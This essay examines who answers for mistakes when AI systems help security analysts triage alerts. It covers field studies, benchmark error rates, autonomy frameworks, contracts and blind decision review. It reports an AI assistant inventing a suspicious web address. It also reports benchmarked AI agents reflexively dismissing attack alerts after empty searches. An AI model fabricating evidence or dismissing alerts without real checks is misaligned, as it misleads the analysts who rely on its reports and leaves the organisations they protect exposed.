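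Three tickets are too few for a reliable comparison, and the analysts may still have been getting used to the system. Screenshots can also mislead, because they don't prove that the AI looked in the right place. One analyst noticed from a screenshot that a search had found nothing because it covered only one type of log. In a hurry, the same analyst might have filed the screenshot as proof that there was nothing to find.

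The researchers also found that the Companion had invented a suspicious web address, which appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst caught it by asking the Companion where the address had come from. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

### Fear, haste or local knowledge?

Defensive escalation does not explain these results well. Analysts who mainly feared missing an attack could have protected themselves by leaving the Companion's warnings in place, which would also have taken less work than rewriting them.

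Local knowledge explains many of the changes. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts filed as benign, 15 came from a single rule, which fires when a machine uses a Cloudflare tunnel. Such a tunnel lets people outside a network reach a computer inside it. Attackers use them, but so do students, and this network had many students' own devices on it. The Companion had no tool for checking how common tunnels were on campus, but the analysts knew from experience.

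Under the invented 0.1% threshold used earlier, closing these alerts is right if one tunnel in 2,000 belongs to an attacker, but wrong if one in 500 does. Analysts can't easily tell from experience which rate is closer to the truth, because they seldom hear about the attacks they have closed as harmless.

Some dismissals may also have been reflexive. The researchers don't explain why the other 11 uncertain alerts became benign, and deleting a recommendation saves someone the work of carrying it out. But analysts added their own screenshots to 51 tickets, and on 12 they filled in details that the Companion's searches had failed to find. The three main users' median times per ticket ranged from 7.6 to 20.6 minutes. Those times include interruptions and waiting for the Companion, so they show only that the analysts weren't typically closing tickets within seconds.

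Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so it is unknown how many were closed wrongly. This matters most for the 38 benign drafts, because if the Companion missed an attack in one of them, the analyst also missed it and signed the report.

Analysts could also write their own standing instructions for the Companion, including when it should drop a line of inquiry. On the 55 tickets where they had, the median similarity between the draft and the filed report was 98.2%, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. An analyst who tells the system when to stop looking bears some responsibility for what it doesn't find. Analysts with a closure target could use the same feature to automate the reflexive dismissal of alerts, though the study contains no sign that anyone did.

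The study's conditions probably encouraged analysts to be careful. They chose which tickets to give the Companion, so they may have avoided the ones they expected it to get wrong. The SOC had not officially approved it, and analysts used it at their own risk, with its builders available to answer questions. Banstola and colleagues point out that trust could change once management adopts such a system. Official approval would give analysts an excuse for following a bad verdict. Management might also expect them to close more tickets, since the researchers estimate that the Companion saved its main users 30% to 50% of their time.

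### Who answers for the AI's mistake?

At the university, responsibility formally stayed with the analyst. Practitioners elsewhere are less certain. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organizations, including seven analysts, nine security engineers, two SOC managers and four chief information security officers (CISOs). The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the earliest describe experience with models that have since been replaced.

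One CISO asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake: "The analyst? The SOC manager? The CISO? The vendor?" The CISO added that customers whose files are encrypted because of one won't care about the technology and will want accountability. The CISO was worried about a future dispute, not describing a real one. The Capita and SingHealth cases suggest that a regulator would hold the organization responsible whichever of the four had erred, but that would not help an analyst whose employer was deciding whom to discipline.

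Participants named seven human factors that lead analysts to rely too heavily on AI, including time pressure, fatigue and lack of expertise. Another was that analysts feel less personally accountable for a decision they share with an AI system. Practitioners believe this about themselves and their colleagues, but Thurner and colleagues did not measure it. If the practitioners are right, analysts may check less while their formal responsibility stays the same. In the flight simulator experiment described earlier, pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more.

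A SOC manager described how analysts could gradually hand decisions over to the model. The model works, so one day they skip the review because that is easier. They skip it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone having noticed. No manager would have decided to let the AI close alerts, so after a missed attack the organization would find only the last analyst who skipped a review.

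Most participants thought language models should lean toward false alarms and leave the final check to a person. One said "it's better to overreact." This is sensible as long as a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted investigation, but it also affects who gets the blame. A system that flags nearly everything will rarely fail to flag an attack, so most missed attacks will be ones that it flagged and a person closed.

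The SOC manager gave an example of how people learn to close such alerts. A model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because it had no information about the backup schedule and large encrypted transfers at night can be a sign of theft. An analyst who sees this alert every morning will stop investigating it. If a thief then copies data out at the same hour, the analyst will probably dismiss that alert too.

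Earlier research on SOCs, including work by Alahmadi and colleagues, focused on false alarms. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said the CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees, which already uses a language model to triage some alerts. In almost every interview, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because it could let a real attack through. The researchers had listed over-reliance among five risks for participants to discuss, which may have made it seem more important, but participants had raised similar concerns before they saw the list.

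Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a language model's errors, although others thought the model was most useful to junior staff. The university avoided this problem by letting only experienced analysts use the model. A SOC that is short of experienced analysts has the strongest reason to give AI to its juniors, but it also has few people who can check what those juniors sign.

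### How often AI systems dismiss real attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, reports error rates for systems that triage alerts without an analyst. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave each system the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Each system could search the logs before it escalated or dismissed an alert. Five common ways of organizing a model's investigation missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest, in which the model makes a few searches and decides in one pass, missed the fewest.

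The models often behaved like hurried analysts. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts, as if an empty search were evidence that the activity was harmless. Four of the five also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. This is close to reflexive dismissal, although the models were under no pressure to meet closure targets or avoid annoying tier 2 analysts. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, this corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into mistakes.

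The researchers then built their own system, AIDA, in which one AI agent proposes a verdict and a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning. A third agent decides, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Two kinds of website scanning accounted for 220 of the attack alerts, and AIDA caught 217 of these. It caught only one of the other five, which are too few to give a rate. Two of those five came from an attacker gaining greater privileges on a machine, and AIDA missed one of them.

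All these figures come from GPT-4.1, a model released in April 2025, and newer models may do better. When the researchers ran AIDA on five other models, its score ranged from 0.10 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. If a supplier replaces the model inside its product, the error rate could change a great deal without the customer doing anything.

Whether an organization can reasonably let such a system close alerts depends on what share of the alerts in its queue come from attacks. In the benchmark, where that share was 18%, 0.7% of the alerts that AIDA dismissed were real, seven times the invented 0.1% threshold. If only 1% of alerts came from attacks and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, a dismissed alert would have a 0.03% chance of being real, and the organization could sensibly leave it closed. For the best of the five common approaches,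 the chance would be about 0.4%, which is still too high.

There seems to be no public account from 2026 of a named organization suffering a breach because an AI system closed a real alert. This is only slightly reassuring, since an organization would have to discover the intrusion, trace it to the alert and publish what it found. The closest evidence is in The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026), which describes an industry report based on more than 25 million alerts. Memory scans after 82,000 of them found 2,600 active infections, and the endpoint detection software had already wrongly marked 51% of the infected machines, or about 1,300, as "mitigated". The article doesn't specify how many of those verdicts came from machine learning. Its figures also deserve some caution, because it gives 1% of 450,000 alerts as roughly 54, when the correct number is 4,500.

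Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports on customer trials in which Stellar Cyber's software closed 8,047 tickets by itself as false positives. People and the software reached the same verdict 99.7% of the time, compared with 67% at the university. These are the supplier's own figures, and agreement does not establish accuracy, because analysts who saw the software's verdict first may have followed it. If the 0.3% disagreement rate applied evenly, people would have disagreed with about 24 of the closed tickets. The company keeps a human review step, and its spokeswoman said that one missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident."

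### Levels of autonomy and levels of responsibility

ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports that 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations in a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells systems that do this. But *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work. Researchers have proposed several scales for deciding how much an AI system may do by itself, and some of these scales identify who is accountable for the system more clearly than others.

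Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, define five levels, from 0 for manual work to 4 for full autonomy. At levels 2 and 3 the AI dismisses false positives automatically, with analysts overseeing the dismissals. They calculate the appropriate autonomy A from the task's complexity C, its risk R and the analysts' trust in the AI, T, each between 0 and 1:

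**A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)**

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much a task's complexity and risk affect autonomy. If both weights are 0.5 and the task is as complex and risky as possible, the formula reduces to A = T, so trust of 0.95 would put even this task at level 4. If trust is complete, autonomy is complete whatever the risk, and the human share of control, which Mohsin and colleagues define as 1 − A, falls to zero. Trust depends on the AI's past performance, its uncertainty and how well it explains itself. The formula has no term for who is responsible for a mistake, and a footnote places governance outside the article's scope.

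*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) defines people's roles more specifically. At the second-highest of its five levels, the machine acts alone within limits set by an "accountable owner", while a supervisor can stop it and checks a sample of its actions afterward. At the highest level, there is an accountable owner but no supervisor. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) adds the rule that an AI agent should have no more autonomy than the organization is prepared to accept accountability for. This rule is useful because it makes an organization decide what it will accept accountability for before the AI closes its first alert, rather than after a breach. The organization still has to name an accountable person and give them the authority to switch the system off.

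A supervisor who checks only a sample will miss many errors. If 24 of Stellar Cyber's 8,047 closures were wrong and a supervisor rechecked a random 5% of the 8,047, or about 400 tickets, the sample would contain just over one wrong closure on average, with a 29% chance of containing none. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos names the first 90 to 180 days of use as the time to review an AI system's decisions. Checking more heavily at the start makes sense, but a later change of model would be a reason to start again.

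Some scales sort AI systems by what they do to the network. *SecODD* (2026) has three tiers, for systems that only advise, systems that take reversible steps to contain an attack, and systems that take high-impact actions such as revoking someone's login. The third tier carries the heaviest duties, including independent validation and financial responsibility. Closing an alert is hard to place on this scale because it does nothing to the network. It also looks reversible, since anyone can reopen a ticket. But wrongly closing an alert about a real attack can go unnoticed, because it doesn't lock out a user who would complain the same morning.

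*SecODD* also makes the supplier responsible for disclosing the system's known limits, warning customers when its performance drifts and recording which version of the model was running. These records would help establish whether a missed attack resulted from a fault in the product or from how the customer used it.

### What a supplier might owe its customer

Contracts may leave the customer with most of the risk. According to GRC Outlook's *AI Governance in the SOC*, suppliers' contracts assign liability to the organization that uses the tool, while boards believe the CISO is responsible. This is a trade publication's generalization, and terms can differ between suppliers. If a contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $100,000 and a missed attack costs $5 million (both invented figures), the customer bears 98% of the loss even when the supplier is entirely at fault.

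A contract between a customer and a supplier also doesn't bind a regulator. Regulators fined SingHealth and CPSL even though other organizations ran their security. An organization that let a supplier's AI close its alerts would probably still have to show that this was an adequate way to protect people's data.

*The 3 a.m. Question*, a marketing article from the supplier D3 Security, proposes three tests for responsible autonomy. The organization should be able to prove what the AI did, show that a human could have stopped it, and identify the check that each consequential action passed. For closed alerts, the second test is too easy to pass. An analyst could have reopened any of the 8,047 tickets in Stellar Cyber's trials, but it would be unfair to blame the analyst for leaving a ticket closed if nothing had drawn attention to it.

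A dispute over an allegedly wrong all-clear reached the courts before AI systems of this kind existed. In December 2015, the Las Vegas casino operator Affinity Gaming sued Trustwave, a security firm it had hired in 2013 to investigate a theft of customers' card data. Affinity alleged that Trustwave had wrongly assured it that the breach was contained, and that another firm, Mandiant, later found that it was not. The case concerned an investigation by people after a known breach, which is a larger job than triaging one alert.

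Even so, Affinity complained that it had relied on a provider's firm conclusion, and a customer does the same when it lets an AI system's benign verdict close an alert. A supplier that fears such a claim has a reason to make its system label doubtful alerts uncertain, because it is harder to sue over an alert when the system gave no firm conclusion. Analysts at the university deleted that uncertainty from 26 reports, so if one of those alerts later proves real, the firm conclusion on file will have come from the analyst.

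## Reviewing the decision instead of the outcome

An investigator who opens a ticket after a breach already knows that the alert was real. The main proposal for correcting this hindsight bias is to judge whether the analyst's decision was sound on the evidence available at the time. That could reduce both reflexive dismissal and defensive escalation. Closing alerts without looking would become riskier, because reviewers would catch it even if every alert happened to be harmless. Analysts would also have less need to escalate defensively if they knew they wouldn't be blamed for closing an alert for good reasons, even if it proved real.

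Two older practices are similar to this proposal: the blameless postmortem, which Google uses after outages, and "just culture", an idea from aviation and healthcare.

### Google's blameless postmortems

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, write a postmortem after a serious failure. It records what happened, why, and what they will do to prevent a repeat. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's first book on site reliability engineering, tells them to look for causes without blaming any person or team, and to assume that everyone involved meant well and "did the right thing with the information they had". The chapter advises this because people who expect punishment hide problems.

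A second chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, in a later Google book, gives an example. Google was using automated software to wipe the disks of one rack of machines it was retiring. The wipe worked but a later step failed, so staff ran the process again. By then the list of machines to wipe was empty, and because of a bug the software treated an empty list as an instruction to wipe every machine of that type worldwide, which it did within minutes. Disciplining whoever reran the process would have left the bug in place. Google added checks to the software instead, and a similar failure three years later did much less damage.

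Engineers are still accountable under this system, but for the repair rather than the mistake. Each follow-up task has a named owner, a priority and a tracking number.

Google's first chapter does not distinguish error from misconduct because it assumes good faith. That is a problem for a SOC that wants to know whether an analyst's decision was sound, since a reviewer who assumes it was can't find out. Google also usually writes postmortems after bad outcomes, such as downtime or lost data. A SOC that did the same would review missed attacks but not careless closures that did no harm. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures, and the claim concerns service reliability rather than security analysts.

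### Who decides what counts as negligence

*Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* describes the usual version of just culture, in which an honest mistake is acceptable but negligence, recklessness and willful violations are not. The chapter comes from a book by Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who doubts that anyone can reliably tell these categories apart.

Dekker (2008) argues in *Just culture* that an act's culpability depends on the language people use to describe it, so the critical question is who gets to draw the line between acceptable and culpable acts, not where the line goes. If an analyst closes an alert after two minutes, a breach investigator may call it negligent, while the manager who set the closure target may have called it efficient the month before. Someone studying staffing levels may see an analyst with 90 more alerts to get through. A SOC that takes Dekker's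 argument seriously should decide in advance who will judge such cases, and should not choose the manager who set the target or chose the tool.

Dekker's argument is most convincing for cases like that one. It is less convincing for the IHiS response manager's silence in July 2018, because that silence is hard to reconcile with him doing his job.

### Letting people off the hook

Dekker himself acknowledges the main objection, and *Building a Just Culture* quotes his remark that, to many people, blaming the system "seems like a cop-out" that lets irresponsible staff escape blame. A review that presumes good faith will sometimes excuse negligence, and it may leave victims with nobody who has to answer to them. A patient whose records were stolen from SingHealth would get little satisfaction from hearing that a system had failed. Blaming the system can also protect managers. Capita's SOC was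 short of analysts because people had decided how many to employ, and a report that gives only "understaffing" as the cause holds none of them to account.

In his reply, Dekker concedes that improving systems is not enough, because people who do dangerous work nearly always have some discretion. He then questions what it means to hold them accountable. According to the publisher's summary of his *Just Culture*, retributive accountability means asking which rule was broken, who broke it and what the consequences should be. Restorative accountability means asking who was hurt, what they need and who has to provide it. Under the restorative approach, an analyst who missed an attack might owe the victims a full and honest account rather than a resignation.

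Punishment tends to discourage honest accounts. In an interview published by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, the interviewee says "just culture" usually means a way to hold employees accountable without suppressing safety information. The response manager testified frankly and was then dismissed, which shows how easily these two aims can conflict.

This is a good reply when the analyst made an honest mistake. Victims learn more if the analyst can speak freely, and a regulator can still fine the organization without naming any analyst, as happened with Capita. The reply is weaker when the analyst recognized an attack and concealed it. A promise not to blame people should exclude such concealment from the start. Victims also need to see the account, which they can't do if the review stays inside the company.

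### A review procedure for a SOC

A SOC could combine these ideas with the research on outcome bias in a four-step procedure. This procedure is a proposal, and the studies described below test parts of it only indirectly.

Reviewing a decision starts with a record made at the time. When analysts close or escalate an alert, they note what they checked, what they found and the reason for their decision. The software saves the tool's verdict, any AI draft, the search results and the length of the queue, because logs expire and the reputations of internet addresses change. A reviewer who repeats the searches a year later may see evidence that the analyst could not have seen. Nobody could write a note on every alert in a queue as long as NCSA's, so analysts who close alerts in bulk would record the rule they applied, and reviewers would judge the rule.

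Next, the SOC takes a random sample of closed and escalated alerts, perhaps 20 of each a week for a team of ten analysts. If it reviewed only closures, analysts could protect themselves by escalating everything. The sample should also include some alerts that nobody answered in time, because otherwise the review would miss delays like Capita's.

The sample will rarely contain a missed attack. If 0.05% of closed alerts are real, 20 closures a week will include one about every two years. But the sample can show how well analysts decide. Each of the ten analysts would have about 52 tickets reviewed in three months. An analyst whose decisions are unsound 10% of the time would have about five bad ones among them, and an analyst at 30% would have about 16. It would take many years to see that difference in missed attacks.

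The reviewer then judges each alert without knowing how it turned out. The reviewer first sees only the evidence, without the analyst's name or decision, and writes down whether to close the alert, escalate it or investigate further. After that, the reviewer sees what the analyst did and why. Baron and Hershey's results suggest that telling reviewers to disregard the outcome would not be enough. To hide the outcome, the SOC can mix known missed attacks in with similar tickets. In a small team everyone will recognize the ticket behind a breach, so an outsider has to judge that one. Once the judgment is recorded, the SOC should look at the outcome, because a missed attack may show which log the SOC should have been collecting.

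Finally, the reviewer traces each unsound decision to its source.

| What the reviewer finds | Source of the error | Who has to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was missing or the verdict was misleading | Tool | Whoever maintains the detection rule, or the supplier |
| The evidence was there, but the analyst had no time to look | Staffing | The manager who sets shifts and targets |
| The playbook left out the check that mattered | Procedure | Whoever maintains the playbook |
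| The analyst had the time, the evidence and the instructions, but did not check | Person | The analyst and their supervisor |

Because an error can have more than one source, the SOC can give the same evidence to several colleagues before blaming the analyst. If most of them also close the alert, replacing the analyst would achieve little. A single lapse calls for training, and a repeated one may justify discipline. Misconduct is a separate category that includes recording a check that never took place or hiding an attack after recognizing it. Both are misconduct regardless of how the alert turned out, so the response manager's silence in July would have failed even this review.

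### Two identical closures

In a hypothetical example, two analysts, Ana and Ben, each get an alert because an office laptop has contacted a website registered a week earlier. Both find that the site has a clean reputation, that the laptop sent it very little data, and that one of the detection rule's last 2,000 alerts proved to be an attack. Each closes the alert after six minutes. Four months later, investigators trace a breach to the alert that Ben closed.

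Both analysts were right to close the alert. The chance of an attack was 0.05% in each case. At the costs used earlier, $200 for a false escalation and $199,800 for a missed attack, closing the alert had an expected cost of 0.0005 × $199,800, or about $100, while escalating it had an expected cost of 0.9995 × $200, or about $200.

A reviewer who starts from the breach will look only at Ben's ticket, and Ben may lose his job. Ana may even get credit for closing hers quickly. If their colleagues respond by escalating every alert from this rule, the next 2,000 alerts will cost about $400,000 in wasted investigations to catch one attack that would do half that much damage. A reviewer who saw both tickets without knowing the outcomes would approve both, and their colleagues would have no reason to change how they handle these alerts.

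In a variant of this case, antivirus software had flagged each laptop the day before, and neither analyst looked for other alerts. If such a detection is 50 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, the probability of an attack rises to about 2.4%, or 24 times the escalation threshold, so both analysts should have escalated. Investigators who start from the breach would still examine only Ben's decision, but a blind review finds the same mistake in both tickets. Ana therefore fares worse under blind review than under the usual kind. Since both analysts missed the same check, the reviewer should look at the playbook before criticizing either of them.

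### Can analysts explain their decisions?

The procedure depends on analysts recording the reasons for their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested whether they can. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe worked through six real cases from their own systems, all raised by fixed rules. They had their normal tools and 30 minutes. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words.

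| Result | Decisions (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Right decision, right explanation | 22 |
| Right decision, wrong or vague explanation | 35 |
| Right decision, no explanation | 3 |
| Wrong decision or none | 12 |

The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time but correctly explained only 37% of those decisions. (The abstract gives 39%, which seems to leave out the three blank explanations.) The gap was widest in a case where developers' ordinary work had set off alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one of them could explain why. Some confirmed that the activity had simply felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence was reliably associated with better explanations.

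The paper is inconsistent about one of the six cases, which involves a routine Windows connection check. It counts the case as a false alarm but describes it in a footnote as a true one, because that machine should never have made the connection. If the footnote is right, the number of correct decisions falls from 60 to 54, or 75%.

Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided many of the right decisions, but acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason and expressed it badly. The analysts had about five minutes per case, and an explanation that only repeated the security product's verdict did not count. Either way, a reviewer who relied on the written reasons would have rejected 38 of the 60 right decisions, and might have passed a bad decision by someone who writes well. Reviewers should therefore give the saved evidence more weight than the analyst's note.

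Saved evidence might also settle a common dispute about whether analysts had access to the information they needed. Several analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the SOC's list of its machines, and they had not found it in time. Going by the table of error sources, the cause could be a badly designed tool, too little time or an analyst who needs training. A record of what the analyst searched would help show which.

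### What analysts look at before they decide

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) observed five junior analysts at a commercial SOC who thought aloud through 400 investigations, and coded what the analysts considered. The analysts examined the affected machine's activity in 97% of investigations, but considered related or earlier alerts in only 48%. For alerts from real attacks, the second figure was 50%. Ana and Ben skipped the check for related or earlier alerts, so their mistake would not have been unusual.

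The order of the work also varied between analysts. One, having opened the wrong log, switched eight times between opening logs and looking up addresses. A short investigation can still be careful. In 24 cases, analysts dismissed a harmless alert because the website had returned a "not found" error. A reviewer should accept a decision based on one fact if that fact is enough to justify it.

An earlier experiment at the same kind of SOC tested whether analysts make better decisions when they follow a set structure. For *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with three senior security specialists to divide an investigation into 13 steps. The steps cover whether the alert is relevant, what other alerts surround it, what the machine was doing, and whether there is evidence of an attack. Analysts still make the decision themselves, which leaves some room for the judgment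 that strict process accountability can discourage.

Ten junior analysts, five of whom used the process, each triaged 80 alerts from a pool of 200. A tier 2 analyst had labeled 50 of the alerts, including all 22 from simulated attacks.

| | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all labeled alerts | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Correct on attack alerts | 39 of 44 (88.6%) | 29 of 44 (65.9%) |
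| Correct on harmless alerts | 53 of 56 | 53 of 56 |
| Escalated, out of all 400 decisions | 67 | 47 |

The whole improvement came from attack alerts. The analysts using the process escalated 20 more alerts, but only ten of those were attack alerts. The other ten came from ordinary traffic that nobody had labeled, so most were probably false escalations. The researchers did not measure how long the process took. They also didn't assign analysts at random. The first five recruits got the process and extra training in it, and the next five got neither.

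Without the process, new analysts with the SOC's normal training got a third of the attack alerts wrong. An employer who dismissed one of them over a single missed attack would be punishing ordinary performance.

The analysts' notes also show how a reviewer could catch mistakes before they cause harm. One analyst dismissed a botnet alert because the connection contained only ten packets, reasoning that "below 50" meant it was safe. That cutoff applied to password guessing, a different kind of attack. A reviewer could spot the misunderstanding from the written reason, though not from a ticket marked only "benign", and correct it in one conversation. Kersten and colleagues suggest that managers measure how analysts perform at each step instead of counting the alerts they handle. This would fit the NCSC's advice to measure analysts by their knowledge.

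### The cost of keeping and checking the record

Analysts can keep this record without much more typing. For the 2025 study, Kersten and colleagues built a tool that prompts analysts for each kind of evidence, fetches some of it automatically and stores their notes. Four other analysts used it to investigate alerts from the original set. In 89% of their 36 investigations, they considered related or earlier alerts. On attack alerts, the median number of actions fell from eight to 5.5. The comparison covers what analysts looked at, not whether they decided correctly, and the groups worked about a year apart. The researchers also warn that the simplest alerts may take longer, because analysts keep looking for evidence after they have enough.

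Reviewing decisions takes senior staff away from other work. In the 2023 experiment, the tier 2 analyst labeled only 50 of the 200 alerts because labeling them all would have taken too much time from their regular job. At ten minutes each, 40 reviews a week would take just under seven hours. A team of ten could probably spare that time. Capita's understaffed SOC would have struggled to, but its problem was already clear from its response times.

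Reviewers will also disagree with each other. The three people who marked the explanations in Moosmann and colleagues' study agreed on 82% of their judgments before discussing them, and they had far more time than a SOC manager would. If reviewers at a SOC disagreed as often, about seven of the 40 weekly judgments would be in dispute, so a SOC should not fire an analyst because of one reviewer's judgment of one ticket.
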